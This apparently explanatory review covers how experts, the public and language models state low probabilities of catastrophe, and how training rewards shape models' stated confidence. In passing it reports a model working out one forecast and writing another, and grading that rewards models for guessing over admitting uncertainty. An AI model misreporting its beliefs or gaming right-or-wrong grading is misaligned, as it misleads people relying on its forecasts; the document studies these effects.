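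Small losses seem to have little effect on the probabilities people state. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu showed people a grid of cells in two colors, or a jar of beads in two colors, and asked for the chance of drawing one of the colors at random. People's estimates were no higher when that color would win them money than when it would lose them money.

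*Estimating the Probability of Negative Events* (Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn, 2009) used much worse outcomes, although only in stories. Participants again saw a picture showing the event's objective probability. They judged the event more likely when the story made it extremely bad than when it was closer to neutral. The picture was the same in both cases, so the severity of the outcome gave them no information about its frequency.

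Harris and colleagues argue that this results from the consequences of being wrong, rather than from fear distorting people's beliefs. The psychologist Elke Weber had given the same kind of explanation in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (1994), a review of research on judgment and choice. Weber argued that people consider whether an overestimate or an underestimate would do more damage, and lean towards the safer error. They might overestimate the chance of a flood, for example, because losing a house is worse than wasting some sandbags.

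A numerical example shows how far such caution could move a report. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 90% chance that a catastrophe is impossible and a 10% chance that its probability is 1%. Her belief is the weighted average, 0.1%. Suppose also that the penalty for a wrong report is proportional to the size of the error, but is larger for underestimates than for overestimates of the same size. If the penalty for underestimates is more than nine times as large, her best report is 1%, because the larger penalty outweighs the nine-to-one odds that 1% is too high. If it is less than nine times as large, her best report is zero. Her belief is the same in both cases, and 0.1% is never her single best report at any ratio.

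Severity would then be a reporting incentive, and showing the expert more data on past catastrophes would help only by reducing her uncertainty. The explanation works only if the person is uncertain. A person who knows that the chance is 1 in 1,000 has no range of estimates to choose from. Someone who judges the proportion of colored cells by eye has a small range, and an expert on an unprecedented catastrophe has a very wide one.

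Two comparisons could separate a cautious report from a changed belief. Harris and colleagues' result involved a controllable event, one that someone could still prevent, so an underestimate could do harm. If severity changed the belief itself, it should raise estimates just as much for events that nobody can prevent. The second comparison would use a small bet. After participants give their estimates, the researcher could ask how much they would pay for a ticket that wins $1 if a randomly drawn cell has the dangerous color. A worse story would raise that amount only if it had made participants believe the chance was higher. Because the disaster is fictional, a dollar is worth the same to them whichever cell comes up, so the bet avoids the main problem with bets on real catastrophes.

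Harris and colleagues' result fits cautious reporting better than a general tendency to believe the worst. It does not rule out a change in belief, since a frightening story might draw people's eyes to the dangerous cells and make those cells seem more numerous.

Severity can also affect how people interpret a forecast. In *Communicating Environmental Risks* (2011), Harris and Corner varied how bad an event's consequences were while keeping its frequency the same. People took the same verbal expression of probability to mean a higher number when the consequences were worse. An expert who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" may therefore leave her readers with a higher probability than she had in mind, even if she did not adjust her wording out of caution.

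## Surveys and tournaments on catastrophic risk

In laboratory experiments, researchers could compare the probabilities people reported with the true ones, which the researchers had set. Nobody knows the true probability of a global catastrophe, so readers of an expert survey have to rely on indirect checks, such as whether the answers stay about the same when the question is asked in a different form.

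### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made individual forecasts, refined them in teams and wrote out their reasons. The institute gave prizes for good explanations. For questions about distant dates, it paid forecasters for predicting one another's answers, since it could not wait for the outcomes.

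The table gives median estimates for the period to 2100. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The figures for AI come only from the AI experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the figures for all causes in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

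*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that months of argument barely changed these numbers, with neither side materially moving the other. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments. They also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might narrow their disagreement. The best one they found would, on average, have narrowed the gap by about one percentage point.

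The two groups were much closer over a longer period. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. For the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics had given 0.12% for the near-term question, so they were not simply avoiding large or small numbers. Much of the disagreement between the groups seems to be a real difference in beliefs about timing, although a motive for playing down the near-term risk could produce the same answers.

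Tournament participants also divided imaginary money among the risks, which gives a rough check on whether their choices fit the probabilities they stated. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), yet they gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. These answers are compatible because an extra dollar may achieve more against a neglected risk. When they were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion, assuming nobody was spending anything yet, they gave the most to nuclear risk.

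### Accuracy since 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. One measure was the year in which AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did so in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

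These errors are underestimates, whereas reporting a 1-in-1,000 chance as 1% is an overestimate. However, the four measures tend to move together, so the errors are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. A forecaster can also be too sceptical about progress and still overstate the danger. Forecasters did better over a shorter period. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a separate survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on AI benchmarks but too low on revenue growth.

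Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. Scores on such questions can't show that forecasters exaggerated, because a forecast of 1% scores worse than a forecast of zero when the event doesn't occur, even if 1% was the correct probability.

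The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and views about long-term risk, which weakens one argument for trusting the lower estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which used the tournament's estimates to weigh the costs and benefits of faster science, preferred the superforecasters' estimates partly because of limited earlier evidence about their track record. Its other reasons included the finding that people with lower estimates were better at predicting what others would say. The accuracy results don't undermine that argument, but predicting other people's opinions is a different skill from predicting catastrophes.

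Newer estimates come from a standing panel of 339 experts, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe on the same scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the medians.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
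|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimate for 2030 is more than ten times as high if AI progress is rapid. An expert who used to say 0.1% and now says 1% may therefore have changed her mind only about the speed of progress. A reader who quotes the 1% without mentioning that it assumes rapid progress would exaggerate the experts' estimate tenfold.

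### Percentages and "1 in X"

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When the question asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten example probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president. They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

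The first estimate of extinction is 750,000 times the second. Treating the lower one as the public's real belief would be a mistake, because a chance of 1 in 15 million by 2100 means roughly one extinction in a billion years, while a typical mammal species lasts around a million. Yet the median for AI was about half the median for all causes in both formats (40% and 50%). People seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how the two risks compared but almost no idea how large either was. If so, many of them had no settled belief about the size of either risk that the survey could record or distort.

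Rounding to whole percentages explains part of the difference, but it can't easily produce an answer of 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes this argument to defend the organisation's surveys of AI researchers, where the median is also about 5%. Many of those researchers answered 10% or more, and those answers are also unlikely to be failed attempts to express tiny probabilities. AI Impacts concedes that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for much smaller fractions, but correcting them would not move the median.

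The examples probably mattered too. A person with no firm view might choose a listed event that seems about as unlikely as extinction and give a similar probability. Percentages can also influence answers, because people mostly see them in settings such as elections, where the chances are seldom tiny. The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so it can't separate their effects. Adding two more groups could separate them. One would give percentages after reading that the chance of death by lightning is 0.0003%, and the other would fill in X after reading only about common events, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

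Careless answers can also push an estimate up, since a number near zero has far more room to rise than to fall. If nine people in ten say 0.1% and the tenth says 50%, the average is 5.1%, but the median is still 0.1%. For noise to produce a median of 5%, it would have to raise most people's answers. That could happen if unsure people shift their answers about a tenth of the way towards 50%, much like the traders in Bürgi and colleagues' model of Kalshi. In the "1 in X" format, an extra zero cuts the probability tenfold, so noise can push the answer down as easily as up.

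### Are experts less exposed?

The size of the effect surprised the organisers. One of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller in the tournament itself, because most experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an answer by a factor of 750.

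AI Impacts doubts that low-probability comparisons generally lower people's estimates, and knows of only one study that has observed this effect. It argues that if the effect were general, researchers who had thought hard about AI's effects on society would give lower estimates than other researchers, because they would have come across such comparisons by now. In its surveys, they give similar or somewhat higher ones.

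Experts' answers depend on wording. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year, and others for the year by which the chance would reach a given level. The two forms are logically equivalent, but researchers answered them differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a later survey of 2,778 researchers, in which random groups answered different versions of a question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% when the cause was AI advances in general and 10% when it was human inability to control AI, although the first includes the second. This twofold inconsistency is much smaller than the public's. But no version asked for an answer as "1 in X", so the survey did not test the change in format that had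 shifted the public's answers so much.

Tournament forecasters may also have been anchored by their background material on AI, which listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them 5%. But superforecasters gave a median of 0.0001% for extinction caused by AI before 2030, and the expert panel gave 0.08% for a catastrophe by the same date if progress is slow, so both groups can evidently use numbers below 1%.

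The natural next step is to give both formats to experts. The institute listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among its research aims in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

### What experts might gain by misreporting

An expert can also have a settled belief and report something else. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that among people who work on AI safety, a high "p(doom)", as insiders call the estimate, has become a way to signal identity and commitment to the cause.

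## Language models' forecasts scored against outcomes

Language models have answered thousands of forecasting questions about elections, strikes, prices and court cases whose outcomes are now known, whereas experts' forecasts of global catastrophes can't be scored yet. Comparing the models' forecasts with the outcomes can show whether the low probabilities they state are too high or too low, but not why. A probability that is too low may be what the model believes or a result of what its training rewarded.

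### Events that models called unlikely

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The questions closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search for news. 40% of the events happened. The table covers the events to which a model gave a probability below 10%.

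| Model | Forecasts below 10% | Average forecast | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 5.4% | 7 (19%) |
| Kimi-K2 | 38 | 4.7% | 10 (26%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 3.9% | 26 (36%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 4.8% | 2 (20%) |

All four models' forecasts for these events were too low. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts implied that about two of its 36 events would happen, but seven did. If its forecasts had been right on average, seven or more would happen by chance less than once in 300 tries. The sample is small, though, and the true frequency could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The same model did well in the next band up, where its forecasts averaged 15% and 6 of 32 events (19%) happened.

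The fifth model, GPT-5.2, made only one forecast below 10%, probably because it misread the question. Nel asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 seems to have given the probability that its own answer, "yes" or "no", was correct. It gave 104 events a probability above 90%, and only 34% of them happened. Yet only 28% of its answers at that level of confidence were wrong, so many of those answers must have been "no".

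The same confusion appears in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026). GPT-4.1 answered 88% of 25 geopolitical questions correctly but got a Brier score of 0.40, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score could not have exceeded 0.34. Some reports of dramatic overconfidence therefore come from scoring a model's confidence in its answer as though it were the probability of the event. This mistake does not explain the errors in the table, because it would put a confident "no" in the highest band instead of the lowest.

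A model can understate the probability of these events and still overstate that of catastrophes. If it assigned 5% to anything that sounded unlikely, its forecasts would be too low for events that happen 19% of the time and fifty times too high for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Nel's lowest band groups forecasts of 9% with forecasts of 0.1%, and testing the 0.1% forecasts separately would require far more than 36 events.

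### Newer models and better research

Newer models are better calibrated than the first ones researchers tested. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, recounts that models of the GPT-3 generation did worse than a constant forecast of 50% because they tended to give very high or very low probabilities.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested much more recent models on 287 questions, as of July 1, 2026. The models could search old news and a filtered version of the web. The researchers sorted each model's forecasts into ten bands and averaged the gaps between forecasts and outcomes. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an average gap of about 6 points if its forecasts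 were spread evenly over the bands. GPT-6 Astra's result is no evidence of miscalibration, but Claude Opus 5.5's gap is too large to attribute to chance. The measure ignores the direction of the gaps, so it cannot show whether either model's low forecasts were too low or too high.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,417 questions from October 2025, using a frozen collection of web pages. Its calibration measure averages the squared gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. The square root gives a typical gap of about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 10 for GPT-5.4, 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5 for Grok 4.20. Grok was the best calibrated but the least accurate. Liptay and colleagues compare it to a meteorologist who always forecasts London's average chance of rain without checking the radar.

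They also describe the leading models' calibration curves as sagging, like those of human forecasters. A curve sags below the line of perfect calibration when events happen less often than the models predicted, which is the opposite of Nel's result. But the description covers the whole curve, not just its low end.

Calibration also depends on the evidence a model has. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to rely on summaries gathered by others, its typical gap rose from 7 to 12 points on the same questions, and GPT-5.4's rose from 10 to 16. The lack of any search may therefore account for part of the error Nel found. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports small calibration errors for many models over 1,367 events, but the models were shown current market prices and could have taken their good calibration from those.

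### Excessive caution

FutureSearch, the forecasting company behind the 1,417-question test, also published *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 25% chance that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It had multiplied the 1.1 million ballots cast in the primary by a past ratio of 1.22 to get 1.34 million, but called the ratio unstable. More than 2 million people voted. The model also gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, after describing the way it later passed. It gave a 10% chance that the United States or Venezuela would confirm direct contact, which also happened.

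FutureSearch calls these forecasts underconfident and Nel describes models as overconfident, but in both cases the errors at the low end were probabilities set too low for something that happened. A forecast of 8% can be described as confident that the answer is "no" or as cautious about predicting a break from the usual course of events, but neither description fits a model that exaggerates unlikely dangers.

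The examples are weak evidence of a general tendency. Human experts found them while reviewing 130 of the model's worst forecasts, and judged that only 24 of the 130 contained a serious reasoning error. Events correctly given an 8% chance still happen about one time in twelve. The New York calculation justified a probability only somewhat above 50%, because its result was just 3% above the threshold and the ratio varied between elections.

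Other evidence suggests that doubting an event will happen usually improves a forecaster's score. In a later test with 2,015 yes-or-no questions, FutureSearch found that most of Claude Opus 5's largest wins over other models came from correctly forecasting that an event would not happen by its deadline.

The model seems not to have reported its belief in the New York forecast, since it worked out one answer and wrote another. FutureSearch suggests that training against overconfidence could cause this. But the 25% could also be the model's belief, if it gave the calculation little weight because turnout ratios vary. The actual turnout can't show which explanation is right, so a researcher would have to see which probability the model acted on.

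Models also make alarmist errors. Karkar and Chopra asked a model whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. It answered "no" with 85% confidence. After reading headlines about a possible increase, it answered "yes" with 65% confidence, but the increase did not happen. This is a single example, but heavy news coverage could raise a model's forecast of a catastrophe in the same way.

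### Forecasts of growth that may reverse

Epidemics and currency collapses grow quickly until something stops them. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested how well 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, forecast this kind of growth. For each quantity, a model gave its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentile forecasts. The outcome should exceed the 90th percentile forecast one time in ten.

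Merrill and colleagues scored the whole set of levels with the continuous ranked probability score. It takes the forecast probability that the outcome will exceed each possible level and adds up the squared errors. They then compared the models' accuracy with their rank on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models were always more accurate, and −1 that they were always less accurate.

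The researchers built a simulated world from FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer players run rival civilizations. Each language model read a report on a game in progress, then forecast a civilization's treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score at seven increasingly distant points. Because the games were new, no model could have seen the outcomes in training. More capable models forecast better at the nearest point, with a correlation of +0.67, but worse at the furthest point, where the correlation was −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). The correlation was still negative, at −0.56, among the 11 models that reasoned at length by default, although with so few models this could be chance.

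The correlation at the furthest point was negative for the four quantities that often fall during a game and positive for the other two (a civilization cannot lose technologies, for example). Only the result for the treasury was clear on its own. Treasuries were especially prone to collapse, losing more than 40% from their peak in 91% of games. For the four quantities that often fall, the problem was the 90th percentile. More capable models raised it to follow the growth so far, which left it far above the outcome when that growth ended, and they hardly changed their 10th percentile.

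To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics. In their model, the number of new infections each day is

β × susceptible people × infected people / population,

where β measures how easily the disease spreads. While almost everyone is still susceptible, each infected person infects about the same number of others, so cases grow by a roughly constant percentage a day. Between day 70 and day 149, a public health measure cut β by 30% to 70%. The language models received 60 days of rising numbers, without being told what the numbers were, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62.

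As a control, the researchers used series that rose in a straight line and then dropped. More capable models did better on these (correlation +0.61), and also when the drop was permanent (+0.70). A sudden fall alone therefore doesn't make more capable models do worse. They did worse when the fall followed accelerating growth, because a model that extends such growth for 210 days can overshoot by a factor of thousands or millions.

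### Why yes-or-no questions missed the problem

Suppose two models forecast the daily cases in an epidemic. One assigns an 80% chance to 1,000 cases and a 20% chance to 5,000. The other assigns an 80% chance to 1,000 and a 20% chance to 5 million. If the question is whether there will be more than 2,000 cases a day, both forecasts are 20%, and if the epidemic ends up at 1,000, both get a Brier score of 0.04.

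The full score adds up that squared error of 0.04 for every level between the outcome and the high figure. The first model scores 0.04 × 4,000 = 160, and the second scores 0.04 × 4,999,000, or about 200,000. A yes-or-no score cannot exceed 1, so it cannot measure how far a forecast overshot.

Merrill and colleagues checked this explanation by turning the models' forecasts for the four falling quantities into yes-or-no forecasts. More capable models did better on these, with a correlation of +0.50 between capability and performance. Under the full score, the correlation for the same forecasts was −0.51.

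The models mostly understated the chance of high outcomes. At the furthest point in the game, outcomes exceeded the models' 90th percentile 39% of the time on average, when the correct rate was 10%. In measles data, 16 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded it 79% of the time. The more capable models came closer to the correct frequency, but when their high percentiles were wrong, they were wrong by enormous amounts.

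Which kind of error matters depends on how the forecast is used. A hospital planning beds needs to know how large an outbreak could be, while someone asking whether deaths will pass a tenth of humanity needs only the chance of passing that level. For measles, more capable models were better at forecasting whether outcomes would pass each threshold the researchers tried, the highest of which was the level that 90% of outcomes stayed below. A catastrophe threshold is far higher, in the range where the extreme overshoots occurred.

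### Measles, COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation

The pattern also appeared in historical data. In each case the models received only the numbers.

| Data | Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 1,339 | +0.64 at 2 weeks, −0.41 at 20 weeks |
| Daily COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices after December 2005 | 19 cities | −0.67 at 36 months |
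| Prices during hyperinflation | 12 episodes | −0.59 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew the growth had reversed. This choice favors forecasters who expect little growth. Forecasts with a high upper tail would have looked better if prices or cases had kept rising. The measles seasons were not selected this way, so the measles result is stronger evidence. But measles outbreaks always peak and decline, so even this result doesn't show how models do when a reversal is only a possibility. For influenza, which grew less explosively, there was no clear relationship between capability and accuracy.

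Telling the models what the numbers measured had mixed effects. Giving them the country and starting date raised the correlation for COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39. Adding one sentence to explain that the measles numbers described a communicable disease moved the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country and period made no difference for hyperinflation.

The models had the relevant knowledge. Four of them identified the inflationary crisis in 46 of 48 answers when the researchers asked what had been happening in each country. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)", but it then followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

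The same model had calculated New York's turnout by multiplication and then moved its forecast away from the result, giving the calculation too little weight. In Brazil, it gave too little weight to a reason for doubting a calculation. A general bias towards caution or towards alarm would not explain both errors.

### Size and post-training in Llama 3.1

Capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways, including their size and their post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. To separate the effects of these two, Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Two had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and two had 405 billion. At each size, only one version had been post-trained. Each model continued each of 100 new epidemic series and 100 straight-line series ten times. The table gives the average errors 210 days ahead,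 excluding the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of series.

| Version | Epidemic, average error | Epidemic, median error | Straight line, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, raw | 3,100 | 190 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 1.1 million | 230 | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, raw | 67,000 | 680 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 36 quadrillion | 23,000 | 5.8 |

Larger model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the combination made them worse than either did alone. At the smaller size, post-training barely changed the median error but increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the epidemics. At the larger size, it increased the error at least tenfold in 63% of them. The worst forecasts were impossible because they exceeded the simulated populations, which had at most a million people.

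These models only continued a row of numbers and were not asked for a probability or an explanation, so a habit of wording answers to please a reader is an unlikely cause. Post-training combines instruction-following, safety training and rewards from human ratings. Meta has not released the stages separately, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rewards.

### "Unlikely", "improbable" and impossible

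Models often express a low probability in words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models to give each of eleven expressions a number from 0 to 100. Most gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people had in 20 earlier studies. They also gave "likely" and "probable" higher numbers than people had, but by a margin about 2 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance.

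A reader who takes "unlikely" in the usual human sense will therefore infer a lower probability than the number the model would have given. Harris and Corner found that people read the same word as a higher probability when the consequences are worse, so for a catastrophe the two effects may partly cancel.

The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked what number the word meant. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. For Llama 3 8B the difference was 28 points, which is worse than always answering 50. Even an error of 4.5 points is too large for rare events, because it is 45 times a 1-in-1,000 chance.

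The probabilities that language models assign to text are a poor guide to what is possible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models trained only to predict text, comparing the probabilities they gave to paired sentences. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from an explorer (odd but possible) or from a brake (impossible). In the hardest pairs, only the impossible sentence ended in a word related to its topic, and every model gave the higher probability to the impossible sentence at least half the time. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. These were older models, and the study did not ask them to state a probability, so a current model might answer correctly if asked.

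### Forecasts of catastrophe

Scores on ordinary questions are not a sound basis for correcting models' forecasts of catastrophe, such as the four leading models' median of 1.1% for the period to 2030. Claude Opus 4.5's low forecasts in Nel's test were 3.6 times too low, and applying that factor to the 1.1% would raise it to 4%. But the factor comes from questions where 40% of the events happened. For events that almost never happen, the model's low forecasts could easily be too high.

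Geopolitical questions are probably the closest of the scored questions to catastrophes such as a nuclear war. Searching for news helped least on these questions, where Wang and colleagues found little or no improvement, perhaps because the coverage was largely commentary and competing predictions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol also declined to answer some questions, mostly political ones, so their scores leave out part of the most relevant subject.

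Models' forecasts of ordinary events also depend on how the question is asked. When Lu gave models the same news articles but asked them to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the result, the Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199.

For catastrophes, researchers could ask models for both percentages and "1 in X", two formats in which the public gave very different answers. They could also reword the survey question that Kauk used. If a model gives 10% for the original wording and 0.1% for a new one, the 10% may just repeat the survey's published answer.

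## Training experiments: what rewards do to a model's stated probabilities

Scoring a model's stated probabilities against outcomes can show that they are wrong. A training experiment can also help show why, because the researcher chooses the reward and can hold the rest fixed. Training takes the place of an incentive for a model. The model writes several answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the network so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. This process doesn't require the model to want a high score.

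### Text, raters and checked answers

Developers train a model in stages, and Wagner and Abend argue that the stages train it toward different probabilities. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text, and it scores best when the probability it gives each possible next word matches how often that word comes next. Suppose 60% of the writers who finish the sentence "The chance of a nuclear war this century is" write 10%, and 5% of them write 0.1%. The best-scoring model gives those two answers probabilities of 60% and 5%, whether or not the majority is right. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the color of a yellow one. People who think a catastrophe is extremely unlikely may likewise rarely give a number for it.

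In a later stage, people compare answers, and the developer trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. For a catastrophe, raters judge the number without seeing an outcome, so they can reward only how reasonable it looks. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Jixuan Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models favor answers that express high confidence. It isn't obvious which way this would push an estimate of catastrophe, because a confident "it won't happen" is a probability near zero, but a rater who likes caution may prefer 1%. Preference training can also help. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Katherine Tian and colleagues in which models trained this way stated confidence that was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to the words in their answers.

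Developers also reward answers that a program can check. As with the biased coin, the best single guess about a nuclear war this year is "no" whether the chance is 0.1% or 40%, so this training pushes the probability of the word "no" towards 100%. Wagner and Abend therefore call it a category error to read that probability as an overconfident forecast. They recommend using the number the model prints instead. This avoids the problem, but the printed number will be accurate only if training rewards accuracy. Developers can use outcomes to do this for strikes and elections. For catastrophes, the printed number depends on the text the model learned from, what raters liked, and whatever carries over from other questions.

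### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing never has a lower expected score than answering "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of obscure facts. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

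Kalai and colleagues also told four leading models of late 2025 the penalty for a wrong answer. When a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost nine, a model should have answered only if it was more than 90% sure. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

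Right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward accurate confidence, and training with it can make a model's stated confidence less accurate. Damani and colleagues used this grading to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer. After training, 63% of the model's answers were correct, and its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 37 percentage points, the same as if it had always claimed to be 100% sure. On six other sets of questions, 53.9% of its answers were correct and its error was 46 points, which also matches constant certainty. Before training, its error on those sets was 40 points, with almost the same accuracy.

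### Paying for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues then changed the reward. The model wrote an answer and a confidence *q*, and earned

1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer was right, and −*q*² if it was wrong.

The new reward is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model does best by stating a confidence of *p*, which earns *p*² on average. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With this reward, the calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 3 points, and accuracy barely changed, at 62.1%.

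Bani-Harouni and colleagues rewarded Llama 3 8B with the log score instead. The model wrote its answer first, and training acted only on the confidence it then gave, as a whole number from 0 to 10. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast real events, using the negative Brier score as the reward. They used 10,000 Polymarket questions in date order and later added 100,000 machine-written ones.

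| Study | Tested on | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 53 points | 3 |
| | Six other sets | 40 | 21 |
| Damani and colleagues, trained on mathematics | Mathematics | 39 | 10 |
| | Five other sets | 45 | 25 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, trained on trivia | Trivia | 35 | 2 |
| | Medical exam questions | 45 | 11 |
| | Common-sense questions | 28 | 29 |
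| Turtel and colleagues, trained on forecasts | 1,265 later Polymarket questions | 8.9 | 6.2 |

A suitable reward therefore greatly improves calibration on the kind of question used in training, and usually improves it less on other kinds. Instructions alone helped much less. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34. Reward training improved calibration less in Turtel and colleagues' experiment than in Damani and colleagues', partly because Turtel's model started out much better calibrated. Some of Turtel's improvement may come from combining seven runs of the model in the final forecasts.

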